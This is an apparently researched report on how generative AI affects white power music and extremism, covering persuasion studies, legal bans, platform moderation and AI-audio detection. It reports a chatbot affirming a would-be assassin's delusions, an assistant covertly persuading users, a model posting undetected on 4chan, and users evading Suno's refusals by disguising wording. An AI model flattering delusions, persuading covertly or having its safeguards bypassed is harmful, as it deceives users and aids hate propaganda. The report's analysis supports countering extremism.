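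The ordinary version of the same model was about as persuasive. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its starting level. The chatbot's arguments for the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Mainstreaming depends on people repeating an idea, so this result is reassuring, although participants' real friends were not going to read the posts.

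Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with groups that included elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions. On British policy questions, the debaters moved people's agreement by about 8 points out of 100 and AI moved it by about 13. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which suggests that AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information.

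Recruiters in the white power scene rarely won people over with information. A chatbot can produce 300 words of evidence in a second, which gives it an advantage in a debate, but it can't introduce anyone to a group of friends.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured an action, donating real money to Save the Children. AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Giving to a respected charity is a much smaller step than joining an extremist group, and a donor can do it alone within minutes.

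All of these participants had agreed to a conversation about a chosen topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a specially built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

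The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the covert arguments would change about 1 vote in a hundred and the open conversation about 21. The covert assistant rarely had a chance to make its arguments. Participants were supposed to have at least ten conversations a week, but on average basic income came up in only two or three over the whole period, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

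An extremist who secretly controlled a popular chatbot would probably have the same difficulty. Openly extremist chatbots have to attract users first, as leaflets had to attract readers. But the experiment may understate the risk to a lonely person who talks to an AI companion about his grievances every night, because he brings up the relevant subjects himself. The assistant in the experiment also argued against people's existing views, whereas radicalisation often builds on an existing inclination.

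Changing a belief also doesn't necessarily change support for violence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied 1,042 Americans with conspiratorial views about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot lowered their belief in the theories by about 7 points out of 100, but their support for political violence didn't change. That support was already close to the bottom of the scale, so the experiment could hardly have detected a fall. It also didn't test whether a chatbot could raise support for violence.

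### Two men and eleven plots

The best-known chatbot case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. He had an AI girlfriend on the companion app Replika and believed that she was an angel and he was an avenging Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*. Dukić and colleagues note that the chatbot didn't explicitly advocate terrorism but kept affirming his beliefs. He didn't join any group, and his delusions make it hard to say what he would have done without the chatbot.

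Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, found only one other potential case with a political side, that of a 17-year-old in France who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack and said it had partly radicalised him. A defendant has an obvious reason to blame software. Allen still thinks a chatbot is far likelier than a film to push someone towards violence, because a chatbot adapts to its user, while a film is the same for everyone. That is a good reason to expect a difference, but two cases are too few to measure it.

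AI appears much more often in the planning of attacks. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its researchers looked for operational uses, so the count is little help in explaining how the plotters came to their views. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is usually already largely radicalised.

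Extremists could also build chatbots to recruit people. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that members of nihilistic communities were releasing chatbots to work faster than humans could. In December, Allen pointed out that no public information supported his claim.

Chatbots can also imitate a crowd. Baele describes how the developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in 2022 and used it to add tens of thousands of new ones. The human users took a long time to realise that software was posting. People who post there for company could get agreement from software without knowing it, though it could not invite them to meet in person.

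### Where the musical past helps

The history of white power music is most useful for predicting the effects of translated speeches. Like songs, they have a recognisable voice and quotable lines, and people can replay them. They should therefore reach very large audiences but have modest effects on most listeners, and bring in few recruits unless somebody contacts the people who comment. The history is also a fair guide to images, particularly when a group uses them consistently and sells them. It helps to explain why mild short videos last longer, but it is a poor guide to who makes short videos and why, since many of the makers may want only views or commissions.

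Recruiters are a better precedent for chatbots than music is, though only a partial one. A chatbot can talk to people but can't offer them friends, a concert or a place in a group. Its most likely victims are therefore people like the seven of Simi's 34 interviewees who radicalised on their own, and some of them may never join a group. Extremist groups would gain more if a chatbot passed the names of promising users to a human activist, who could follow up with them as Panzerfaust's volunteers were supposed to do with teenagers who liked the CD.

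## Bans, raids and prosecutions

Since the early 1990s, European police have arrested white power musicians and sellers, searched their homes and seized their records. American police can't act against the songs themselves, so they have needed other grounds, such as unpaid tax. Both approaches shut down businesses, at least for a while, but neither ended the scene. An AI-generated song leaves police much less to seize, so it matters which measures depended on there being a band, a label or a warehouse.

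### What a song may say

In most of Europe, inciting hatred against a racial or religious group is a crime, whether in a song or a speech. Section 130 of Germany's criminal code also covers calls for violence against part of the population, and Britain's Public Order Act 1986 explicitly covers recordings. In 2008 Corte and Edwards counted twelve European countries, including Germany, France and Poland, that also punished Holocaust denial. American law is far more permissive. Since the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech, the state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. A record almost never meets that test, partly because fans may not play it until days or weeks later.

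Differences in national law led parts of the business to move abroad. George Burdi, a Canadian, ran Resistance Records from Detroit to avoid prosecution under Canada's hate laws. The German band Landser recorded and pressed most of its CDs abroad. European laws also gave bands a reason to hide their politics, since a group with an openly Nazi name could hardly play in public there. But American bands had a commercial reason to hide theirs, so the laws explain only part of the move to milder names and lyrics.

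### Raids on labels and warehouses

In February 1993, after a wave of attacks on immigrants in Germany, police searched the office of Rock-O-Rama, the Cologne label that had released Skrewdriver's albums. They seized about 30,000 CDs, cassettes and records as evidence for an incitement case. The label's owner, Herbert Egoldt, had been in the business for the money, and he closed it the next year to avoid further legal trouble. Other German labels took over the trade.

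Resistance Records recovered under its own name after the Michigan tax raid of April 1997. On the day of the raid, Canadian police also searched Burdi's home in Windsor and arrested him and two aides. The tax case was minor, because most of the label's customers lived outside Michigan, and it ended in a small fine. SPLC reported that by the end of the year the label was filling as many orders as before the raid. But its magazine stopped for two years, until William Pierce relaunched it in October 1999. The customers' boycott of 2002 and 2003 did the label far more lasting damage than the police had.

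German police still find large stocks of Nazi music. On 30 September 2026 hundreds of officers took part in searches that ntv's *MV leitet internationale Polizeiaktion gegen Nazi-Musik* (2026) describes as led from the north-eastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Teraz.sk's *Pri policajnej akcii proti nacistickej hudbe zaistili 33.000 nahrávok* (2026) reports that police seized 33,000 recordings and also searched homes in the Czech Republic, Estonia, Poland and Italy. The recordings included CDs, vinyl and cassettes, according to iefimerida's *Η γερμανική αστυνομία κατέσχεσε 30.000 ηχογραφήσεις με ναζιστική μουσική* (2026).

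The 33,000 discs seized are slightly more than police took from Rock-O-Rama, but the loss probably does more damage. German labels now press so few copies of each release that this is roughly a year's output for all of them, though some of the discs were surely old stock. It is too early to know whether anyone will go to prison.

### Banning Blood & Honour

Germany's interior ministry banned the German division of Blood & Honour and its youth wing, White Youth, in September 2000. Such a ban dissolves an organisation, lets the state take its property and makes continuing it a crime. Schwertmüller, writing in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, doubted at the time that the ban had done the network much damage, since earlier police action had hindered it only briefly.

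The doubts were reasonable, because members regrouped under the name Division 28, after the positions of B and H in the alphabet. In June 2025, about 25 years after the ban, prosecutors in Stuttgart took action against nine people from a group called Brothers of Honour. According to a question put to the government in the Bundestag, prosecutors accuse them of having kept Blood & Honour going since at least 2022 and organising concerts in the Black Forest area. The ban didn't remove the network, but it made running those concerts a possible crime in itself, whatever the bands sang.

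Spain, Russia and Canada have also banned Blood & Honour. In 2019, France dissolved a branch near Marseille that had only 12 full members, although its concerts drew hundreds of people. We can infer little about what happened to that audience from the dissolution of such a small group. In the Netherlands, the network's branches had mostly collapsed by 2010, apparently without any ban.

Courts can also overturn bans. In July 2023 the German government banned the Hammerskins, which it described as a national organisation with about 130 members in 13 regional chapters. Members sued, and in December 2025 Germany's highest administrative court annulled the ban. The chapters coordinated closely, but the court held that coordination between otherwise independent groups does not prove that a national association exists (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Verbotsfähigkeit der Vereinigung "Hammerskins Deutschland"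 und regionaler Chapter*, 2025). It did not rule on whether the Hammerskins' ideology would justify a ban.

On 8 January 2025 HM Treasury (2025) froze the assets of Blood & Honour, including its aliases Combat 18 and 28 Radio, in the first use of Britain's domestic counter-terrorism sanctions against the extreme right. Anyone covered by British sanctions law needs a licence to give the network money or financial services. SRA's *HM Treasury sanctions UK far-right group* (2025), a notice from the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, lists the government's reasons, including that the network spread music that encourages terrorism and raised funds through events.

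The freeze came 37 years after the network was founded, when its remaining members in Britain were mostly middle-aged men. It didn't stop other promoters, who were selling tickets for the Great Yarmouth weekend that August. It may still deter venues and banks, which have more to lose than fans do.

### Landser

The most ambitious prosecution treated the band Landser, formed in Berlin in 1992, as a criminal organisation. The facts are in the judgment of Bundesgerichtshof (2005), Germany's highest criminal court. The singer wanted to stir up hatred among young Germans and chose illegal lyrics, partly because the scene would see them as brave. The band gave up public concerts, rehearsed in secret at changing locations and sold its CDs through covert channels. The CDs sold very well, and Landser became the cult band of young right-wing extremists.

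In December 2003 a Berlin court convicted all three members of the band Landser. It sentenced the singer, as ringleader, to three years and four months and ordered him to forfeit €5,400. On appeal, the Bundesgerichtshof applied a test for criminal organisations that required at least three people who join together for some time, put the group's will above their own and see themselves as one body with a shared criminal purpose. It found that Landser's name, logo and several years of jointly producing illegal records met this test. The Berlin court had also relied on the band's importance in its market, but the Bundesgerichtshof rejected that criterion, so a group can be a criminal organisation before it sells anything.

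On appeal, the court struck out only the conviction for publicly calling for crimes, because a song attacking Vietnamese people in Germany didn't make clear what listeners should do to them. The song still counted as incitement to hatred, and the sentence stood.

Klaus Tolksdorf, the presiding judge, conceded that it was unusual to see a band this way, but said the case concerned crimes committed on a permanent, professional basis. Sundermeier (2005), in *Ein zwiespältiges Urteil*, warned that prosecutors could soon use the same reasoning against left-wing musicians. Parker, also in *Jungle World*, defended the approach, arguing that criminal law can reach far-right groups too loosely organised for the government to ban as associations. The Hammerskins ruling twenty years later supports this point.

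Prosecutors also pursued the band's helpers. Damm's *Rechtsrock bewährt sich* describes the trial in Halle of a man who had helped distribute a Landser CD produced in London. He confessed, and the judge was lenient. Landser's singer went back to performing with a new band after his release.

### The index

Germany also restricts records without convicting anyone. A federal board keeps an index of media it considers harmful to the young, and shops may not sell or advertise an indexed record to minors. Adults can still buy it unless a court has also ordered its confiscation. In 1986 the board indexed an early album by Böhse Onkelz, a Frankfurt band on Rock-O-Rama. The band later turned against the far right and became one of Germany's best-selling rock acts, so the listing evidently didn't prevent its success.

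The index suits a scene that releases about 100 records a year, because a committee has to examine each one. Streaming services now receive tens of thousands of AI tracks every day. For physical media, the restrictions automatically extend to anything with essentially the same content as an indexed record. That would cover a new pressing, but within minutes a user can generate a song with the same message in different words and another genre, and someone would have to make a new decision about it.

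### Did bans make the music profitable?

Critics argue that the bans created a black market. If shops can't stock a record, underground sellers have little competition, pay no tax and can charge more, and some of the money goes to the movement. Corte and Edwards make part of this argument, and Interpol helped to popularise it by comparing the profit margins on the music with those on hashish.

The high margin on extremist music CDs came from selling directly to fans, and would have existed without any ban. American labels, whose CDs were legal, had the same margin, and their CDs cost about as much as an ordinary pop CD in American shops at the time.

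Illegality also hurt sellers. Corte and Edwards themselves report rampant bootlegging and fierce competition between labels, partly because bands sold the same album to several of them. A label can hardly sue someone for copying an illegal record. In 2000, Verfassungsschutz NRW, the domestic intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia, recorded that the German scene had resorted to campaigning against home-burned copies. Bans probably saved some sellers tax. But the €5,400 that the court took from the singer of Landser, by then the scene's favourite band, doesn't suggest that he had grown rich, though he may have hidden other money.

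This objection barely applies to AI songs. Most are free, and making a free song illegal doesn't give anyone a margin.

### Did bans help the story of persecution?

The other objection is that a police raid seems to confirm what white power promoters tell fans, that they are fighting a hostile society. This objection is harder to answer, and the Landser case supports it. According to the judges, the singer wanted lyrics that broke the law because they would look daring.

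But promoters told the same story in the United States, where the music was legal. They often complained that record shops sold violent gangsta rap but refused white power music. Repealing the bans wouldn't have deprived promoters of the argument, because they could cite a shop's refusal instead of a raid. Illegality also kept Landser from giving concerts, where newcomers could have met members of the movement. The band gained fame but lost much of its usefulness for recruitment. Nobody has measured which effect was larger, or asked a sample of teenagers whether a ban made them more curious about a band.

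Comparing countries doesn't show whether bans work. The British and American scenes faded under very different speech laws, while Germany, with some of the strictest, still had hundreds of bands. Germany may have strict enforcement partly because its scene is large, and nobody knows how large the scene would be otherwise, so its size doesn't show that bans fail. Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because file sharing and streaming cut record sales during the same years. The evidence supports the narrower claim that legal pressure worked best on people like Egoldt who had a business to protect, and less well on committed activists, who changed their name or moved production abroad.

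For AI songs, the more serious worry is that a prosecution could create a martyr. An anonymous generated song has no singer to fill that role until a prosecutor charges somebody. If that person is a seventeen-year-old who typed a prompt, the trial could give the song a human story.

### Who answers for a generated song

No prosecution over an AI-generated white power song is publicly known as of December 2026. The nearest German parallel is the cases prosecutors opened after the Sylt video in May 2024 against people who had sung the xenophobic slogan to "L'Amour toujours". In Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 18.06.2024* (2024), an Alternative for Germany member asked how many such cases there had been in Bavaria and on what grounds. Prosecutors later dropped the incitement investigations over the Sylt party itself. A generated song with vaguer words is unlikely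 to break the law if a chant demanding that foreigners leave doesn't clearly do so.

When a song breaks the law, the obvious defendant is the person who uploads it, because incitement laws mainly punish spreading the material. It makes little difference whether a person sang the words or a model generated them. Someone who generates a racist song and plays it only to himself has normally committed no crime, although in Germany making such material in order to spread it can be an offence. If one person writes the prompt and another uploads the result, prosecutors would have to show what the prompt writer intended.

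The Landser approach would rarely work. One or two users can't be a criminal organisation. Bundesgerichtshof's *Zusammenschluss zu einer kriminellen Vereinigung* (2011) applied this part of the law to people running a far-right internet radio station, so a group doesn't need to perform live or sell records to qualify. But in Bundesgerichtshof's *Voraussetzungen einer kriminellen Vereinigung im Sinne des § 129 Abs. 2 StGB* (2025), the court required a recognisable, firm organisation with mutual obligations and accepted rules, even for groups that exist only online. Strangers who swap songs and advice in a 4chan thread would not meet that standard.

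People who release extremist music anonymously can still be identified. The Austrian neo-Nazi rapper Mr Bond used a pseudonym and gave his songs away online, but police arrested him in 2021, and a Vienna court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2022. The makers of Danny Bones, whose songs no court has found illegal, were identified through an election expense return. Companies that run commercial song generators may hold more information about a user than a 1980s pressing plant did about a customer, because they can keep his account details, his prompts and perhaps his payment records, but a user who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no such record.

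Distributors and music generators are harder to prosecute. Criminal liability for helping someone generally requires knowledge. The man in Halle knew what he was distributing, but a company that passes on thousands of tracks a day usually doesn't. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* reports a vast library of disturbing songs made with Suno and calls for stronger moderation rules. That call concerns the company's conduct and doesn't make Suno the songs' author in law.

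Courts may yet hold AI companies liable for what their generators produce. In a copyright case in November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. By analogy, a company whose generator writes racist lyrics from a one-line request would be more exposed to liability than one whose generator sets a user's own lyrics to music. Nobody has tested this for hate speech. American law is equally unsettled, because the statute that protects websites from liability for what users post was written long before websites could generate content themselves.

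### Labels and notices in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates how people disclose AI content, not its message. Article 50, scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market some extra months to comply, so an unmarked song from the autumn of 2026 may still have been lawful.

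The other duty requires people who use AI to make "deep fakes" to tell the audience that the content is AI-generated, though for creative works a discreet notice is enough. The Act defines deep fakes as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A song in a real singer's cloned voice fits the definition, but a song by an invented rapper may not. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which covers most of the hobbyists on 4chan. A teenager who makes a song at home would therefore be in a stronger position than a far-right party that commissions one.

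Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules would help listeners and streaming services identify AI songs, but a racist song that is correctly labelled complies with the Act.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers illegal content, including songs that break national law. A platform that hosts a user's song isn't liable for it until it knows the song is illegal, and must then act quickly. It must also offer a way to report songs and give uploaders reasons when it removes their songs. The largest platforms, such as TikTok and YouTube, must assess how their recommendations spread illegal material and affect elections, and reduce the risks they find. These rules apply equally to human-made and AI-generated songs.

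The Act depends on someone noticing illegal content and reporting it. It was already fully in force when Geboers and Bösch found that most TikTok posts using a song about killing immigrants stayed online for months, though it isn't known whether anyone had reported them. If the Dutch song against asylum centres was legal, as a Dutch lawyer thought, no notice under the Act could have compelled Spotify to remove it.

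## Shops, streaming services, payment firms and song generators as gatekeepers

Spotify did not need a legal notice to remove the Dutch song against asylum centres, because private companies can choose what they carry. These choices matter most in the United States, where the state can do little about racist lyrics. Gatekeepers are companies that songs or payments must pass through, such as labels, distributors, streaming services and payment processors. Almost anyone can now make a song, but most songs still reach listeners through a few of these companies.

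| Year | Companies that could stop a song | Ways round them |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Record shops, venues, pressing plants | Rock-O-Rama, mail order, secret concerts |
| 2000 | Record shops, web hosts, card companies | The movement's own labels and web shops |
| 2015 | Apple, Spotify, the distributors that supply them | Small mail-order sellers, file sharing |
| 2026 | Song generators, distributors, streaming services, social media platforms, payment processors | Downloadable music models, loosely moderated platforms |

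The white-power music movement depended least on outsiders around 2000, when Resistance Records had its own catalogue, website and magazine. Most of that had gone by September 2014, when, according to SPLC, Micetrap Records took its shop offline, with one of the largest remaining catalogues. The makers of Danny Bones relied on outside companies to stream his songs, show his videos and take money for his T-shirts. Such companies therefore have more power over a far-right AI musician than record shops had over Skrewdriver, if they choose to use it.

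### Apple in 2014, Spotify in 2017

In 2014 the SPLC found 54 racist bands on iTunes and objected to Apple recommending their music as well as selling it. The store's "Listeners Also Bought" section suggested other hate bands to anyone who looked up Skrewdriver, and could suggest one to a shopper browsing a non-racist hardcore or metal band. Until then, outsiders had mostly needed a friend to tell them about these groups.

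Apple had removed 30 of the bands by December, according to Mic's *After years of urging, Spotify is stepping up efforts*. Spotify did not do the same, although the SPLC's list was public. WGBH's *Spotify Removes Racist Music in Response to Charlottesville* (2017) notes that the SPLC published a second report in March 2015 about other services, including Spotify and Amazon.

Spotify removed white supremacist music in August 2017, days after a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended in violence. *Spotify Removes White Supremacist Music After Charlottesville* (Lewis, 2017) reports that the website Digital Music News had just listed 37 white supremacist bands on the service. Mic found that the SPLC had already named 29 of them in 2014. Stereogum's *Spotify Removes White Supremacist Music* (2017) quotes a Spotify spokeswoman as saying that the record companies and aggregators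 that deliver the music were "at first hand responsible" for it. Tidal, a smaller service, removed two hate bands within two days of NPR finding them there. Apple's removals were incomplete, and VICE News' *Spotify is cracking down on white supremacist and neo-Nazi music* found several of the listed acts still on Apple Music.

The SPLC's list had been available to Spotify for almost three years, so the new factor was bad publicity rather than information. Apple also stopped a number of websites from using Apple Pay that week, an early case of a payment firm acting as a gatekeeper. Losing a payment service can hurt sellers who have their own web shops and don't need Spotify.

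These campaigns relied on lists of band names, which work poorly against AI songs. Skrewdriver's name matters to its fans, so a label has to keep using it and a watchdog can search for it. But someone who generates songs can invent a new artist for every release.

Spotify's removals did not rid the service of extremist music. *Amplifying Extremism* (Shah, 2024) reports that the Anti-Defamation League identified 40 white supremacist artists on Spotify in 2022. Spotify responded that it had removed more than 12,000 podcast episodes, 19,000 playlists, 160 tracks and nearly 20 albums for breaking its hate rules. Even assuming a dozen songs per album, it removed almost 50 playlists for every song.

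Any user can make a playlist, and its title and cover picture can be racist even if every song on it is harmless. Shah describes "Save Europe" playlists, which use ordinary dance music for anti-immigrant purposes, and in September 2024 still found playlists with names such as "white pride". Shah was looking for such material, so the examples show that it was easy to find, but not how common it was or how many people played it.

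### What removal does to an audience

Nobody has measured what happened to the listeners of the bands that Apple and Spotify removed. The closest evidence comes from social media. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They sampled a tenth of each organisation's audience, defined as people who had recently viewed more than four of the removed members' posts or had interacted with those members.

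Facebook's investigators finished their work on each organisation at different times, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare people whose organisation had just lost its leaders with people whose organisation still had them. They followed 26,359 users for 44 days. After a removal, the average user saw almost half a hateful post fewer per day. The average was 4.9, so this was a fall of up to a tenth. Thomas and Wahedi still found a fall when they left out the removed members' own posts.

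The people who had seen most of the organisation's posts reacted differently, at first viewing and writing more hateful material than before. A longer comparison, which followed users for 73 days and added a control group of similar Facebook users, showed that this backlash had reversed within two months.

Both researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, which does not share the data on individual users, so outsiders cannot check the result. "Hateful" meant whatever Facebook's software classified as hateful. The study also could not track people who moved to another site.

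Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, avoided that last limit by measuring interest across the whole web. They examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those already banned with those banned later. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower, and views of their Wikipedia page 43% lower, than they would otherwise have been. The effect was much weaker for the best-known third of influencers. The researchers' dataset included Instagram's removal of Tommy Robinson, who was still active in 2026, when he addressed a rally outside Parliament.

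Removing an entire fringe site seems to achieve less. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, taking it offline for about six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, all of whom had agreed to let a research company track their devices.

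During the shutdown, the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. This roughly cancelled out the fall in visits to Parler. The six weeks were a time of exceptional political unrest, so the result might differ in a quieter period.

Other cases support this. When internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, in 2022, its users moved to Telegram but returned soon after the forum was back, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) concludes that Reddit's bans cleaned up Reddit but harmed Voat, a smaller site that took in the banned communities. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions that Voat users' talk about the bans and about moving can't prove that particular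 people moved, because nobody had matched accounts on the two sites.

These findings are compatible because they concern different people. Casual followers mostly don't go looking for a banned group, while committed ones do. Tamar Mitts, a political scientist who studied more than 100 extremist groups, found that the groups plan for this. Mitts says in an interview with Wang (2025), *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, that the groups organise on small platforms with weak rules and post milder material on large ones to reach a wider public. Panzerfaust took a similar approach when it chose the songs for its schoolyard CD.

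Mitts also found that people suspended from Twitter became more likely to post hateful content on Gab, a less regulated site. Small platforms do not always accept groups that move to them. Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, notes that in 2022 the messaging service TamTam removed more than a dozen channels of a white supremacist network that had begun moving there from Telegram. Coordination between companies would leave such groups fewer places to go, but Mitts warns that it would also give a few companies a great deal of power over what people can say.

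Removing AI songs should therefore limit how many outsiders hear them but have little effect on their keenest fans. The Facebook results may also overstate what removal would achieve. Facebook removed the people who held a network together, whereas deleting a generated song removes no organisers, and its maker can upload another the same day. Thomas and Wahedi also expect their findings to apply best to sites where users form communities, and less well to sites that recommend individual posts, which is where AI songs largely spread.

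### Refusals by song generators

AI song generators are a new kind of gatekeeper because they can stop a song before it exists. Suno's terms forbid hateful, threatening and discriminatory output, and the service refuses openly violent or hateful requests. ADL acknowledged these safeguards but found that some users had evaded them by disguising their wording, then shared their methods on extremist forums and channels. ADL recommended that Suno hire more safety staff and make users' prompts public, which would help outsiders understand coded lyrics. Neither Suno nor its partner Microsoft replied.

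ADL collected songs that Suno had generated but did not count the requests that Suno refused, so its examples can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The examples also date from around the time of the Sylt video in 2024, and Suno has since replaced its models. A company that checks only the user's text could improve its screening by also transcribing the finished song and checking the transcript.

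Better checks would still let through vague songs such as the Dutch one, because a generator that refused lyrics like these would also have to refuse a lot of ordinary political argument.

### Detecting AI audio

Detection software looks for traces that a generator leaves in the sound, so it works even when the uploader doesn't disclose that a song is AI-generated. Its weakness is that each generator leaves different traces. In *Melody or Machine*, Batra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a leading detector, trained on Suno and Udio songs, on material from other sources. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of AI songs a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

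| Source of the AI songs | Songs tested | F1 score of the older detector |
|---|---|---|
| Riffusion | 7,057 | 53 |
| YuE, a downloadable model | 5,278 | 69 |
| Cloned voices | 1,166 | 51 |
| Suno 4 | 48 | 65 |

The Suno 4 result is the least reliable, since it rests on 48 songs, which the paper attributes elsewhere to Suno 1.

Batra and colleagues then built their own detector, which also checks whether the voice and instruments fit together as they do in real recordings. It scored 92.5 on a test using generators and versions absent from its training. Suppose a service that receives 90,000 AI tracks a day, about as many as Deezer does, used a detector with that score, and that the detector made both kinds of mistake equally often. It would miss about 6,750 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag as many human ones. Some musicians would lose listeners as a result, so any such system needs a way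 to appeal.

AI-generated music is harder still to detect in short clips. In *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) mixed human and Suno-made music with speech, as television does. One detector classified 99.97% of clean tracks correctly, but its F1 score on the mixtures was 27.6. The best detector scored 61.1. The researchers tested only one version of Suno, and they imitated television rather than TikTok, but both use fragments of music under speech. Much of the audience for Danny Bones came from short clips, where these results suggest that detection would be least reliable.

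### Spotify's AI Persona badge

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced that it would label the profiles of AI artists. According to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*, the company was pushed to act by the Velvet Sundown, a band that had gained a large audience in 2025 before anyone could establish whether its members were real. Williamson and colleagues noted that the announcement also came in the week after reporters had asked Spotify about Danny Bones.

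Spotify lets artists declare themselves AI Personas, and also looks for those that don't. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*, human reviewers and "AI investigative tools" check artists' names and pictures for photorealistic identities that appear to be AI-generated. They start with artists whose audience exceeds a size Spotify has not specified. Artists who receive the AI Persona badge can appeal. By October, the labels on profiles were "AI Persona" and "Likely AI Persona", according to Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*.

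The badge appears on the profile, in search results and beside the artist's tracks in playlists. By default, Spotify also leaves badged artists out of its editorial playlists and automatic recommendations. It can still recommend them to listeners who follow AI Personas, and anyone can find them through search or a link. New listeners are therefore less likely to come across such an artist by chance, while little changes for existing fans.

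Danny Bones, a lifelike skinhead who does not exist, is the kind of artist the badge describes. The Dutch asylum song, the far-right song that reached the most people, would probably escape it, because JW "Broken Veteran", who released it, is a real man using a stage name, and Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". Josua Waghubinger, who had the German hit about a "Talahon", is also a real person. An anonymous maker with a cartoon profile picture would probably escape the badge too, because a cartoon is not a photorealistic identity.

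Spotify's separate AI Credits system shows how an artist made a song, but only if the artist chooses to disclose it (Fu, 2026, *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*). An activist who wants listeners to believe a singer is real has no reason to disclose the use of AI.

Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, notes that Spotify has not necessarily deleted the "slop and spam" it keeps out of its recommendations. Houghton says Spotify identifies such tracks partly by how often listeners skip them. A well-made propaganda song that listeners play to the end would pass that test.

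### Rules against AI and rules against hate

Most of these new measures concern how a song was made or who seems to be singing it, not its message, so they treat a racist song and a love song alike.

| Measure | White power song by a human band | Harmless AI song | AI white power song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hateful content | Removed if someone notices | Unaffected | Removed if someone notices |
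| Refusal by a generator | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stopped if the check recognises it |
| Spotify's badge | Unaffected | Not recommended if the singer is an invented, lifelike person | Not recommended if the singer is an invented, lifelike person |
| Deezer's detection | Unaffected | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Tidal's payment rule | Unaffected | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |

A practical advantage of rules about AI is that nobody has to decide what the lyrics mean. Spotify had already cleared the Danny Bones songs under its hate policy, so it would have kept recommending them. The badge takes them out of recommendations without another judgement about the lyrics.

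The rules apply regardless of a song's message, which is also a serious defect. Skrewdriver would pass every AI rule in the table, and so would a neo-Nazi band that hired a human to sing words written by a chatbot. Someone who generates children's songs under an invented singer's name, however, loses listeners for a reason unrelated to extremism. If services came to treat AI rules as their answer to hateful music, they could neglect the slower work of reading lyrics. Spotify took until 2017 to do that work, even when it had the bands' names.

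Withholding royalties is the weakest measure against propaganda. Houghton reports that Tidal pays no royalties for entirely AI-generated music, while Spotify still pays for genuine plays of it. Tidal's rule makes streaming fraud less attractive, but a propagandist loses little money and keeps the audience. Payment processors can do more damage by cutting off T-shirt sales and donations.

### Downloadable models and copyright deals

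A company can refuse a request for a song only if the user has to go through its service. YuE and DiffRhythm are open-source models that people can download and run on their own computers, where no company checks the lyrics. Batra and colleagues asked volunteers, mainly university students, to choose the better-sounding of two songs, and rated each source on a scale adapted from chess. Human recordings scored 1,033 and YuE scored 958. On the usual chess formula, listeners would prefer a YuE song to a human one about four times in ten. Open-source models were therefore already good enough in 2025 for users to switch to them if Suno refused a request, much as Parler's users went elsewhere.

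A user with a downloadable model can avoid only the song generator's controls. He still needs a distributor to get the song onto Spotify, and he has to pass TikTok's moderators to reach strangers there. Controls at the generator are therefore likely to stop casual users, such as a teenager trying out a racist joke, while distribution controls have to deal with committed ones.

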